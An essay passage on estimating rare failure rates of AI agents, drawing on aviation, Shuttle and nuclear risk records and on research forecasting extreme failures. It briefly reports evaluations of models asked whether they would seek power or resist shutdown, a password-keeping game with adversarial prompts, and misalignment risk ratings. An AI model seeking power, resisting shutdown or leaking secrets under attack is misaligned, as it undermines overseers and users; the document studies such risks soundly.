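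One could test whether a model's developer, training or architecture predicts how often it fails by adapting the method the FAA used for rockets. This would mean collecting many models' results on the same test, grouping them by each criterion and seeing whether the groups differ. AISI's July 2026 exercise covered seven models, which is too few to separate the effect of the developer from the effects of skill and training, especially since five had no incidents.

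The practice of using a separate class for each phase of a flight could also be adapted to agents. If the developer puts a new model into an old harness, the file-deleting defect may carry over if the harness caused it, but not if the old model did. The relevant class would be systems with that harness in the first case and systems with the old model in the second. The developer would still have to test the combination, just as the FAA may treat a rocket made of proven stages as new.

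AI developers have an advantage over rocket makers because they can run the old and new systems on exactly the same tasks. Suppose the old agent failed on 200 of a million customer tasks, and the new agent fails on 60 of those 200. It is more than three times as reliable overall only if it fails on almost none of the tasks the old agent handled correctly. If the developer tries 3,000 of those, chosen at random, and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound is still one in 1,000, or about 1,000 new failures in the million tasks. The total could therefore range from about 60 to 1,060.

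OpenAI's challenging prompts have the same limitation, because they come from earlier models' mistakes. That may be why they missed the rise in extremist content.

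## Whether failures too rare to appear in tests can be estimated

Even if the agent's 1,000 test tasks are a fair sample of what customers will ask for, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take three million tests without a failure, three times as many tasks as customers will run. A popular chatbot may answer a billion requests a day, so lowering its bound to one failure a day would take three billion such tests.

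Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing could not show that software was as reliable as aviation required. AI researchers have recently tried to work around this limit by measuring how close a model comes to failing.

### A million years of testing

The figure most often quoted for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less excessive than it sounds, because even at that rate a large fleet could have a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) repeats a calculation that 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of the critical systems on board.

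In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a system. They assumed it could fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in ten billion hours. A single computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

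The obstacle is the number of inputs to test rather than the number of hours. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall to about 16 months. They thought few real systems would benefit, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to check every answer.

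AI developers are better off in this respect. Suppose the invented agent takes one minute per task. A thousand copies could complete three million tasks in about two days, enough for a bound of one failure in a million. A bound of one in a billion would take the same copies almost six years, and the developer would need a way to check three billion results.

Some engineers hoped to extrapolate from the effect of repairs. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. They fitted a straight line to these rates on a logarithmic scale and extended it. By this extrapolation, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up. Even this estimate assumes the trend continues for another eleven factors of ten below the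 lowest measured rate.

Butler and Finelli also gave an example of how misleading such an assumption can be. Three separately written programs vote on every decision, so the system fails only if at least two of them go wrong at once. Each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the whole system fails about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose at least two programs fail together once in ten million hours, perhaps because different programmers made the same mistake. Engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably never see this, and an estimate that assumed independence would be more than 300 times too low.

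### The odds after a clean run

Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely a system is to keep working after it has run for some time without a failure. They assumed that it fails at a constant rate λ per hour, so that its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). To represent almost complete ignorance, they gave every possible rate the same weight beforehand. After t₀ clean hours, Bayes' theorem turns these equal weights into the distribution t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of survival over that distribution gives

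chance of another t clean hours = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires first observing a billion such hours. For the agent, with tasks in place of hours, 1,000 tasks without failure give an even chance of another 1,000, but only a one in 1,001 chance of another million.

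Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. So they also considered an assessor who wants to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. Under one prior from a standard family, she could reach that conclusion only if she already put the chance at 46% before the tests. Under another, she had to put it at 49.9%. Nearly all her confidence therefore came from what she already believed, since the tests added only four percentage points in one case and a tenth of a point in the other.

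Such a belief could come from the maker's record. If all five of a company's earlier products met the requirement, an assessor who started with a uniform prior over the company's success rate would give the next product a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of meeting it. That is far too low for an airliner. It also assumes that the new product belongs in the same reference class as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building the software that turns a pilot's movements into movements of the wings and tail, and concluded that no convincing measure of similarity existed.

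About twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought it still held, although some details had changed. Computers had become so fast and cheap that engineers could simulate far more tests, so the limits came increasingly from other doubts, such as whether the simulation was accurate and whether the oracle recognised every failure. If the agent's developer is only 99% sure that its checker would notice a deleted file, three billion clean tests do not remove the other 1% of doubt.

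Some writers had cited a fixed limit on the failure rate engineers can demonstrate, of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The researchers they credited with this limit replied that they had never set one, because what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing they can afford. Requirements had also become even stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands.

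### Hundreds of millions of miles

Makers of self-driving cars face a similar problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that companies would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably their cars avoid deaths and injuries. Driving that far would take existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years.

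*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes the best-known of these calculations. By the same 3/n bound, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers in the United States. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

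Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Cars that good would cause about 43 deaths over that distance, compared with 54 for human drivers, and over a shorter distance chance could easily explain the gap. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The distribution works reasonably well for 43 deaths, though the criticism is fair in general.

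Zhao and colleagues replied that these mileages leave out everything an assessor knows before the cars go on the road. An assessor might already be 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. With conservative Bayesian inference, she then needs only 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If she starts with 10% confidence, she needs 476 million miles.

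The method reduces the number of test miles needed, but most of the assessor's final confidence comes from the prior belief. The assessor began 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver, and ended 95% sure that it was no worse than one. Littlewood and Strigini had found the same reliance on prior belief with their million-hour system. The advantage also disappears once the cars have caused deaths. If they caused 43, an assessor who began with 90% confidence would need about 79 billion miles to show the 20% improvement, roughly 16 times RAND's figure. Zhao and colleagues describe the problem of justifying strong enough prior beliefs as unsolved.

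### Measuring how close a model comes to failing

All these calculations treat each test as a pass or a fail. Engineers testing a bridge can learn more, because they can measure how far it bends under a load that does not break it. Littlewood and Strigini thought this impossible for software, which fails on particular combinations of events instead of giving way gradually under stress.

When a language model picks its words at random, a request that has never gone wrong in testing may still have a failure probability of one in a million or one in 50. One in 50 is a much more serious warning. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

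They first find the probability p of the bad output for every request in a test set. For a specific sentence, they can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Otherwise they have the model answer the same request many times and count. They then convert p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, 1% gives −1.5, and 50% gives 0.4. The purpose of this odd-looking formula is to turn a curve into something close to a straight line. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of rare floods, the highest values in large samples tend towards one of three general shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which

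log(share of requests with a higher score) = a × score + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Higher scores are rarer, so a is negative. The riskiest of n requests should have a score that about one request in n exceeds, and setting the share to 1/n gives

score of the riskiest request ≈ −(log n + b) / a

The last step is to turn the score back into a probability, with p = e^(−e^(−score)).

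The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides the logarithm of the failure probability by the same factor. Suppose that one in 100 of the agent's test tasks has at least a one in 100 million chance of failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 between 100 tasks and 1,000, and the forecast halves it again with each further tenfold increase.

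| Number of tasks | Failure probability of the riskiest task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Tests |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Tests |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

An agent like this would pass all 1,000 tests more than 99% of the time. But if the line holds, a few of the customers' tasks will be quite likely to fail. Adding up the failure probabilities over all million tasks gives about six expected failures. Counting passes and fails on the tests could not rule out 3,000 failures, so the forecast would be a great improvement, provided that the line is straight.

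### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. One of Anthropic's models wrote 100,000 such requests for each substance. Using four Claude models, the researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the requests and compared the forecasts with the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

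Their forecasts of the riskiest request's failure probability were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), though 72% were within a factor of ten. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

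Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this was faster. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which a model wrote whole replies, and they checked these for a keyword that would indicate the harmful instructions. The forecasts in that experiment were off by a factor of only about 1.5. The method also did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, although those answers may not predict what a model does in a real task.

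The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues suggest that a forecast for billions of requests would need "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. That seems too optimistic for a test set of 1,000, because a billion requests is six factors of ten away, twice as far as they checked. A developer with a million scored requests would have to extrapolate over only three factors of ten, but nobody has checked whether the line bends in that range.

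### Forecasts that were all too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on WildChat messages labeled "toxic", this time counting a reply as bad if it began with an offensive word. They used eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The forecast was too low for all eleven.

For one small model, a forecast based on 250 messages underestimated the failure rate on 2,050 others by a factor of about 60. This case was chosen to illustrate a large error, but it is still worrying because the deployment was only about eight times the size of the test set. The eleven models received messages from the same collection, so their results are not independent confirmations, and an offensive first word is a rather narrow kind of failure.

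Schwarzer and Niekum divide the possible errors by cause. One cause is chance. The ten highest scores in a small test set vary a lot from one set to another, which typically makes forecasts too high. Another cause is the shape of the true curve. If it bends, the straight line will be too high or too low, depending on the direction of the bend.

The most serious error arises when the test set lacks an entire kind of input. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, a chat model usually refuses forbidden requests but tends to comply with a kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million. A developer who tests a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including one of these. Among ten billion prompts from customers, about a hundred will be of this kind. The line describes how risk rises among the tested prompts, and the rare ones may lie far above it. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals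 little about its behaviour on rare ones, a better formula will not help, because the test data lack the necessary information.

The line is therefore another frequency that depends on a reference class, in this case the requests that somebody happened to collect. Collecting requests at random from real use does not solve the problem, because a sample of a million will still usually miss something that occurs once in a hundred million.

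The hypothetical file-deleting defect would be particularly hard to forecast. A folder name that differs by one character from a name that triggers the defect is no more likely than any other to cause a failure, so the tests contain no near-failures to extrapolate from. The method can work only for failures that become gradually more likely from one request to the next.

### Training a model to fail predictably

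Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the formula. They take a large collection of inputs, split it at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, and use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set. They then adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate, and repeat the process with new splits.

A model could also become predictable by failing more often. When one was trained without any protection against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise the risk of failure on an input.

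In the main experiment, a small language model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially designed attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by a factor of almost 8. Training the model only to leak less, or applying a fixed correction to the forecasts, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

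The model also became much safer. In a version of the game with a larger model, the untrained model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies. The trained model never leaked it, but neither did a model trained simply to leak less.

The improvement on the toxic WildChat messages was smaller. Using a gentler form of training, designed to change the model as little as possible, Schwarzer and Niekum reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of messages held out of training.

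This clever idea does not remove the original limit. The training works on kinds of input that the collection already contains, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new examples of those kinds. To make a model predictable on prompts that occur once in a hundred million, a developer would first need a collection that includes some of them. Schwarzer and Niekum also trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Because the training changes the model, a cautious developer would have to repeat any earlier tests.

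### Looking for failures on purpose

Another approach is to fill the tests with risky inputs and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose that one customer task in a million involves a certain type of folder, and that the agent deletes files in 30% of those tasks. A thousand ordinary tests would almost certainly miss this. The developer instead uses such folders in 500 of the 1,000 tests and sees about 150 failures. To correct for the unusual mix, each failure gets a weight:

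estimated failure rate = (sum of weights of the failures) / (number of tests)

weight = frequency of the input in real use / frequency in the tests

Here the folders are 500,000 times as common in the tests as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. This gives the correct estimate, 0.3 failures per million tasks, from only 1,000 tests.

But the developer had to know about the folders and how often customers have them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that if nobody can find an input that causes the failure, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero. Schwarzer and Niekum add that causing severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even in a test. An agent that can make real payments is one example.

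Wu and Hilton therefore looked for a method that does not depend on finding such an input. They recorded the numbers inside a model just before it chooses a word, fitted a statistical distribution to them, and calculated how often that distribution would lead to the rare word. One version splits each set of numbers into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000, explains that the method only ensures that the parts are uncorrelated, a weaker condition, so the estimates can be biased. Engineers made a similar mistake with Butler and Finelli's three voting programs when they multiplied probabilities that were not independent.

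Importance sampling works better when the developer wants to know how likely a particular request is to produce a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, generate replies with a deliberately unsafe model and weight each one by how likely the real model was to write it. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. With ordinary sampling, 500 replies would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. This could reduce the number of replies needed for Jones and colleagues' method, which requires such a probability for every test request, but it does not help find kinds of request that are missing from the tests.

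The choice of requests also greatly affects the estimates from these newer methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts for the same model.

### What would justify a forecast for billions of requests

A developer who wants to forecast the worst of a billion requests from a million tests must assume future requests will come from the same population as the tests. Jones and colleagues made this assumption and did not study what happens when it fails. They hoped past requests would usually resemble future ones, but acknowledged that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may find new uses for it.

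Showing that the two sets of requests look alike overall is not enough. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two populations can be extremely similar by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores, if the deployment is large enough. A difference as small as one extra request in ten million hardly affects the average but can determine the worst case.

The developer can roughly estimate what share of future requests will be of kinds the tests missed, using a rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The rule divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of test requests. If a million test requests include 50 kinds that appear only once, about 50,000 of the next billion requests will be of kinds that the tests never included. The developer can't use the fitted line to predict failures among those 50,000. The estimate depends on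 what counts as a kind, since someone who treats the same request in two languages as two kinds will find more kinds that appear only once.

A company could get better evidence by saving the forecasts it makes before each release and later comparing them with the worst cases among billions of real conversations. If the forecasts for 20 releases were all accurate to within a factor of ten, the 95% upper bound on the share of releases with larger errors would be about 14%. Applying that bound to the next release assumes that it belongs in the same class as the previous 20. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Schwarzer and Niekum report such a comparison across billions of conversations.

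It would also be difficult to carry out. Suppose a model fails once in 100 million conversations, and an automated checker wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000. In a billion conversations, the checker would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch at most ten real failures. People could read all the flagged conversations, but they couldn't read the rest of the billion to find failures the checker had missed.

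In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini advised avoiding the need for such low failure rates. Guidelines for British nuclear power stations told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. The developer of the agent could do something similar by keeping a copy of every deleted file for a month. If the agent then deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks, most customers will lose a few minutes rather than their work. The developer can support that rate with 30,000 tests without a failure.

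## Whether a poorly founded figure is better than none

Keeping a copy of every deleted file lowers the standard the agent has to meet, but backups can't recover money the agent has sent to a thief. For harms like that, the developer has to decide whether to release the agent before having a defensible failure rate. The developer can state a rough figure anyway, or state none and justify the decision another way.

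### Every release implies a probability

Suppose the release would earn the developer $20 million, and the file-deleting defect, if the agent has it, would cost $100 million in claims. The release makes money on average only if the probability of the defect is below 20/100, or 20%. A developer that cares about the average result and releases the agent is therefore acting as if the probability were below 20%, even if it refuses to give a figure.

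The earlier reference classes gave 5%, 10% and 30%, so this decision depends on the class. If the claims would come to $1 billion, the limit falls to 2%, and the developer should withhold the agent whichever class it uses. A poorly founded figure is good enough when every defensible figure lies on the same side of the limit.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that people who have to choose can't avoid using rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. He says that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He applies this rule to the risk of human extinction from AI, which he compares with the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours that it was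 too cold to launch safely. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died.

One objection is that engineers have objective probabilities, whereas nobody has any for AI. Price replies that this is a difference of degree, since the Thiokol engineers had no large statistical trials either. He is right, but his example supports listening to experts more than it supports stating figures. The engineers were worried because earlier flights had damaged the seals and the forecast was below freezing, and a percentage would have added little.

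Price suggests that AI capable of wiping out humanity should carry no more risk than a commercial flight, which he puts at about a one in 10 million chance of a serious accident. A limit that low could forbid almost anything, because people can imagine a disaster from most inventions and nobody can show that the disaster's probability is below the limit. Price grants that this worry is reasonable in general, but says the estimates for AI are very far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject those estimates. The dispute is then mostly about who has to justify their figure. Price thinks people who want to dismiss the risk should, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people who want to restrict AI should.

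Some decisions don't need a probability. Gasiola and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as putting severity before probability. With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, however rarely it would cause harm. A regulator could likewise estimate probabilities only for systems whose possible harms are severe. This would save a lot of work, but an insurer can't set a premium from severity alone.

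### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, so the old estimates can now be compared with a record. The loss rate was about 1 in 68 flights, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

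IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces these figures to safety studies for Galileo, a space probe that carried plutonium. In the first study, the J. H. Wiggins company noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 launches and once in 34. The committee overseeing the study thought this record too pessimistic because some of the motors were 10 to 20 years old. It simply assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, then added a second figure of 1 in 10,000 on the grounds that the makers had improved these boosters to carry people.

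In 1983 Teledyne Energy Systems reviewed that study for the US Air Force. It found "no quantitative justification at all" for the assumptions and put the boosters' failure rate back at around 1 in 100. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Teledyne's figure for the whole Shuttle as 1 in 35.

NASA's own 1985 analysis started by grading the probability of failures. It gave a fracture in a booster's case or joints, much like the failure that destroyed *Challenger*, a probability level of 2, which a separate table defined as "remote", or 1 in 100,000.

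| Estimated risk per flight | Who gave it | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA's managers | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wiggins study, lower figure | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wiggins study, higher figure | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 39% |
| 1 in 35 | Teledyne study | 90% |

The estimates closest to the actual record agree with counts of failures. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate for each of the Shuttle's two boosters below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that Ullian's rockets had carried no crew.

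This was a dispute about the reference class, and the officials' objection was fair. But they had no record of crewed flights on solid-fuel boosters to use instead, so they used their own target. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer told a committee of Congress that the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". The large class of imperfectly similar rockets gave a far better estimate than this target, which was not based on any flight record.

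The engineers were also somewhat lucky. Ullian's count applied only to the boosters, whereas *Columbia* broke up because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's later risk model to estimate the risk of the earlier flights. Benjamin and colleagues report the result for the first flight as 1 in 12, so even 1 in 100 was about eight times too low at the start. At 1 in 12, NASA should have expected to lose about two Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. According to Hamlin, the risk hardly improved over those 25 flights and fell significantly only after NASA had learned what to fix from events such as the two accidents.

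Those calculations were made with hindsight. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed assessment just before *Challenger*'s last flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk.

Because the managers gave a number, people could at least check their estimate. On the managers' figure, the chance of a loss in the first 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000, and on the engineers' figure it was 22%. The loss of *Challenger* was about 900 times as probable if the engineers were right. Nobody could have calculated that from the word "remote". The check is this powerful only because the managers' figure was so low. If they had said 30%, people would have learned very little from one accident.

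NASA had also seen a figure that was far too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme it hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely, and the answer was "less than 5 percent". Apollo crews then succeeded in six of seven attempts, which would happen about once in 10 million times if the chance were 5% each time. (The spacecraft that flew may have been much better than the design General Electric assessed.)

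NASA's head feared that the figure would do irreparable harm if it became public, and he stopped the work. From then on, NASA avoided numerical risk assessment, which made it harder to get a better figure. IEEE Spectrum calls this a Catch-22, because an agency that did not believe in such assessments did not collect the data they required. NASA kept no running record of how long the Shuttle's components had operated. After the accident, investigators repeatedly asked why nobody had systematically compared damage to the seals with the temperature at launch.

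### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers used a more careful method in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study traced sequences of events that could melt a reactor's core and estimated their probabilities. Its estimate for American power stations was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year.

By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The observed rate depends on what one counts. The first three rows come from Benjamin and colleagues, and the last counts all three reactors that melted down at Fukushima.

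| What one counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents with a core melt | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Only accidents of a kind the study had covered | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Accidents up to and including Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Melted cores instead of accidents | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

The study's figure was therefore four times too low, nearly right, ten times too low or almost seven times too low, depending on the count. None of these counts is clearly right. Counting only the kinds of accident the study covered overlooks its most important omissions. Stopping just after Chernobyl makes the rate look high, as stopping just after any accident would. Counting cores treats three reactors hit by one tsunami as three separate cases. One could also argue that a study of American reactors should be compared only with American reactors, which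 leaves only Three Mile Island and far fewer reactor-years.

There have been too few accidents to show whether the study's figure is right. If it applied to all the world's reactors, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 4%, which is low enough to cast doubt on the figure but not to rule it out.

Even by the harshest count, the study's estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, while that of NASA's managers was wrong by a factor of about 1,500. The study also set out its reasoning, so later engineers could see what it lacked. It had not allowed for the inadequate instruments in the control room at Three Mile Island, and the operators' actions that led to Chernobyl were beyond the scope of any risk analysis at the time.

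Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for risks that analysts have missed or underrated. Judging by later records, early rockets in the Soviet Soyuz family were about ten times as likely to fail as their known risks implied, and early Atlas rockets about three times. Delta rockets needed almost no margin, because their designers had started from an older rocket and replaced its unreliable parts. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, add that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, which makes them too optimistic about early flights. To correct an estimate for a new AI agent this way, a developer would have to decide whether the agent was more like Soyuz or Delta, and so would still need a reference class.

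### Risk estimates for AI models

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt the reactor engineers' method to AI models. They provide a spreadsheet that takes assessors through a model's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could harm. For each entry, the assessors write scenarios and break them into steps. A simple scenario in which somebody misuses a model might have three:

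P(harm) = P(the model has the capability) × P(somebody misuses it, if so) × P(harm follows, if so)

Where data are missing, assessors choose a probability band instead of an exact figure. The highest band runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1, and the lowest covers anything below one in a trillion. Assessors base their choice on test results, reference examples and expert judgement, and must record their assumptions. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, assessors would consider how closely the tests resembled the scenario, then treat the result as partial evidence about one step. When members of a team disagree, they compare their reasons and then report the highest remaining estimate.

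This procedure organises guesses, but it can't make them accurate. Suppose the assessors put each of three steps at 1 in 10, which gives 1 in 1,000 for the scenario. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in 37 to 1 in 27,000. But the written assumptions let a critic see which step to dispute, which was impossible with NASA's table. The procedure will still miss scenarios that nobody thinks of, as the Reactor Safety Study did.

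Wisakanto and colleagues accept that different teams may get different results, that people are bad at telling very low probabilities apart, and that nobody can easily validate an estimate for something that has never happened. They argue that a defensible order of magnitude is still a better basis for a decision than calling a catastrophe "plausible". That seems right when the limit for the decision lies well outside the band. However, the spreadsheet was still an early version in its first user tests, so there was no record like the Shuttle's to compare it with.

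In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor describes how oil companies use rough figures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the essay in December 2025 as its author's own opinion. Assessors round the yearly probability of each accident to a power of ten, grade the accident's severity, and place it on a grid called a risk matrix. Well-run companies routinely accept at most, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. Assessors also report the residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk.

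The engineer takes 5 to 10% as the risk of human extinction, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. The essay compares this with a limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set during the project to build the first atomic bomb. Some scientists feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton decided to leave the project if the probability of this was above 3 in a million.

A survey of opinions is a weak basis for a figure, but the comparison with Compton's limit hardly depends on the figure's accuracy, since even a thousandth of the superforecasters' 0.38% would be above the limit. The more important difference is that Compton's colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk, whereas AI developers have no comparable calculation that could justify a figure below the limit.

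A developer can also publish a word instead of a number. In its 2026 system cards (reports on its models), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic used the same scale both times, it judged this risk to be higher for the later model, which is useful to know. But unless a developer attaches a probability and a time period to such words, one reader can take "low" to mean 1 in 100 per year and another 1 in a million.

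### What each kind of statement needs

The developer of the invented agent could make at least six kinds of statement about it. Each needs different evidence, and some are much easier to prove wrong than others.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Single value: "one failure in 2,000 tasks" | Failures counted in a random sample of real tasks | Far more or far fewer than 500 failures in the million tasks |
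| Upper bound: "at most 3 failures in 1,000 tasks" | About 1,000 clean tests that resemble real tasks | Well over 3,000 failures in the million tasks |
| Range: "a 5% to 30% chance of the file-deleting defect" | Records from several defensible classes | A share of defective agents outside the range, among many similar agents |
| Order of magnitude: "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year" | An estimate for each step, with reference cases | An accident in the first year, or a poor record over many such estimates |
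| Verbal grade: "low risk" | A published scale with odds and a period for each word | Nothing, unless there is such a scale |
| Structured argument: "a separate program blocks any command to delete an original" | Evidence for every step of the argument | One deleted original |

A bound is informative only if the developer says which end of the interval it comes from. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a cautious assessor could report the upper end and a lenient one the lower end, which is zero after 1,000 tests without a failure. A range can also be so wide that no result would contradict it.

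A safety case is a full, structured argument that uses claims and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It suits a system without predecessors because engineers can test many of the claims directly. The developer could spend an afternoon trying to get a deletion command past the blocking program without knowing how often other companies' agents delete files.

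Wisakanto and colleagues criticise safety cases as brittle, because one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. They also warn that a developer may describe a narrower setting than the one in which people will use the system. Doubts about the separate claims also add up. If an argument needs ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. An insurer would want that figure, so a safety case does not remove the need for probabilities.

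A false claim can come to light long before a disaster. The design of the Shuttle's seals did not allow for hot gas to erode them, so when engineers found erosion after earlier flights, they knew something was wrong before any Shuttle had been lost. The flight record could not have revealed the problem, and it was too short to be reassuring. After 24 flights without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate was still about 12% per flight.

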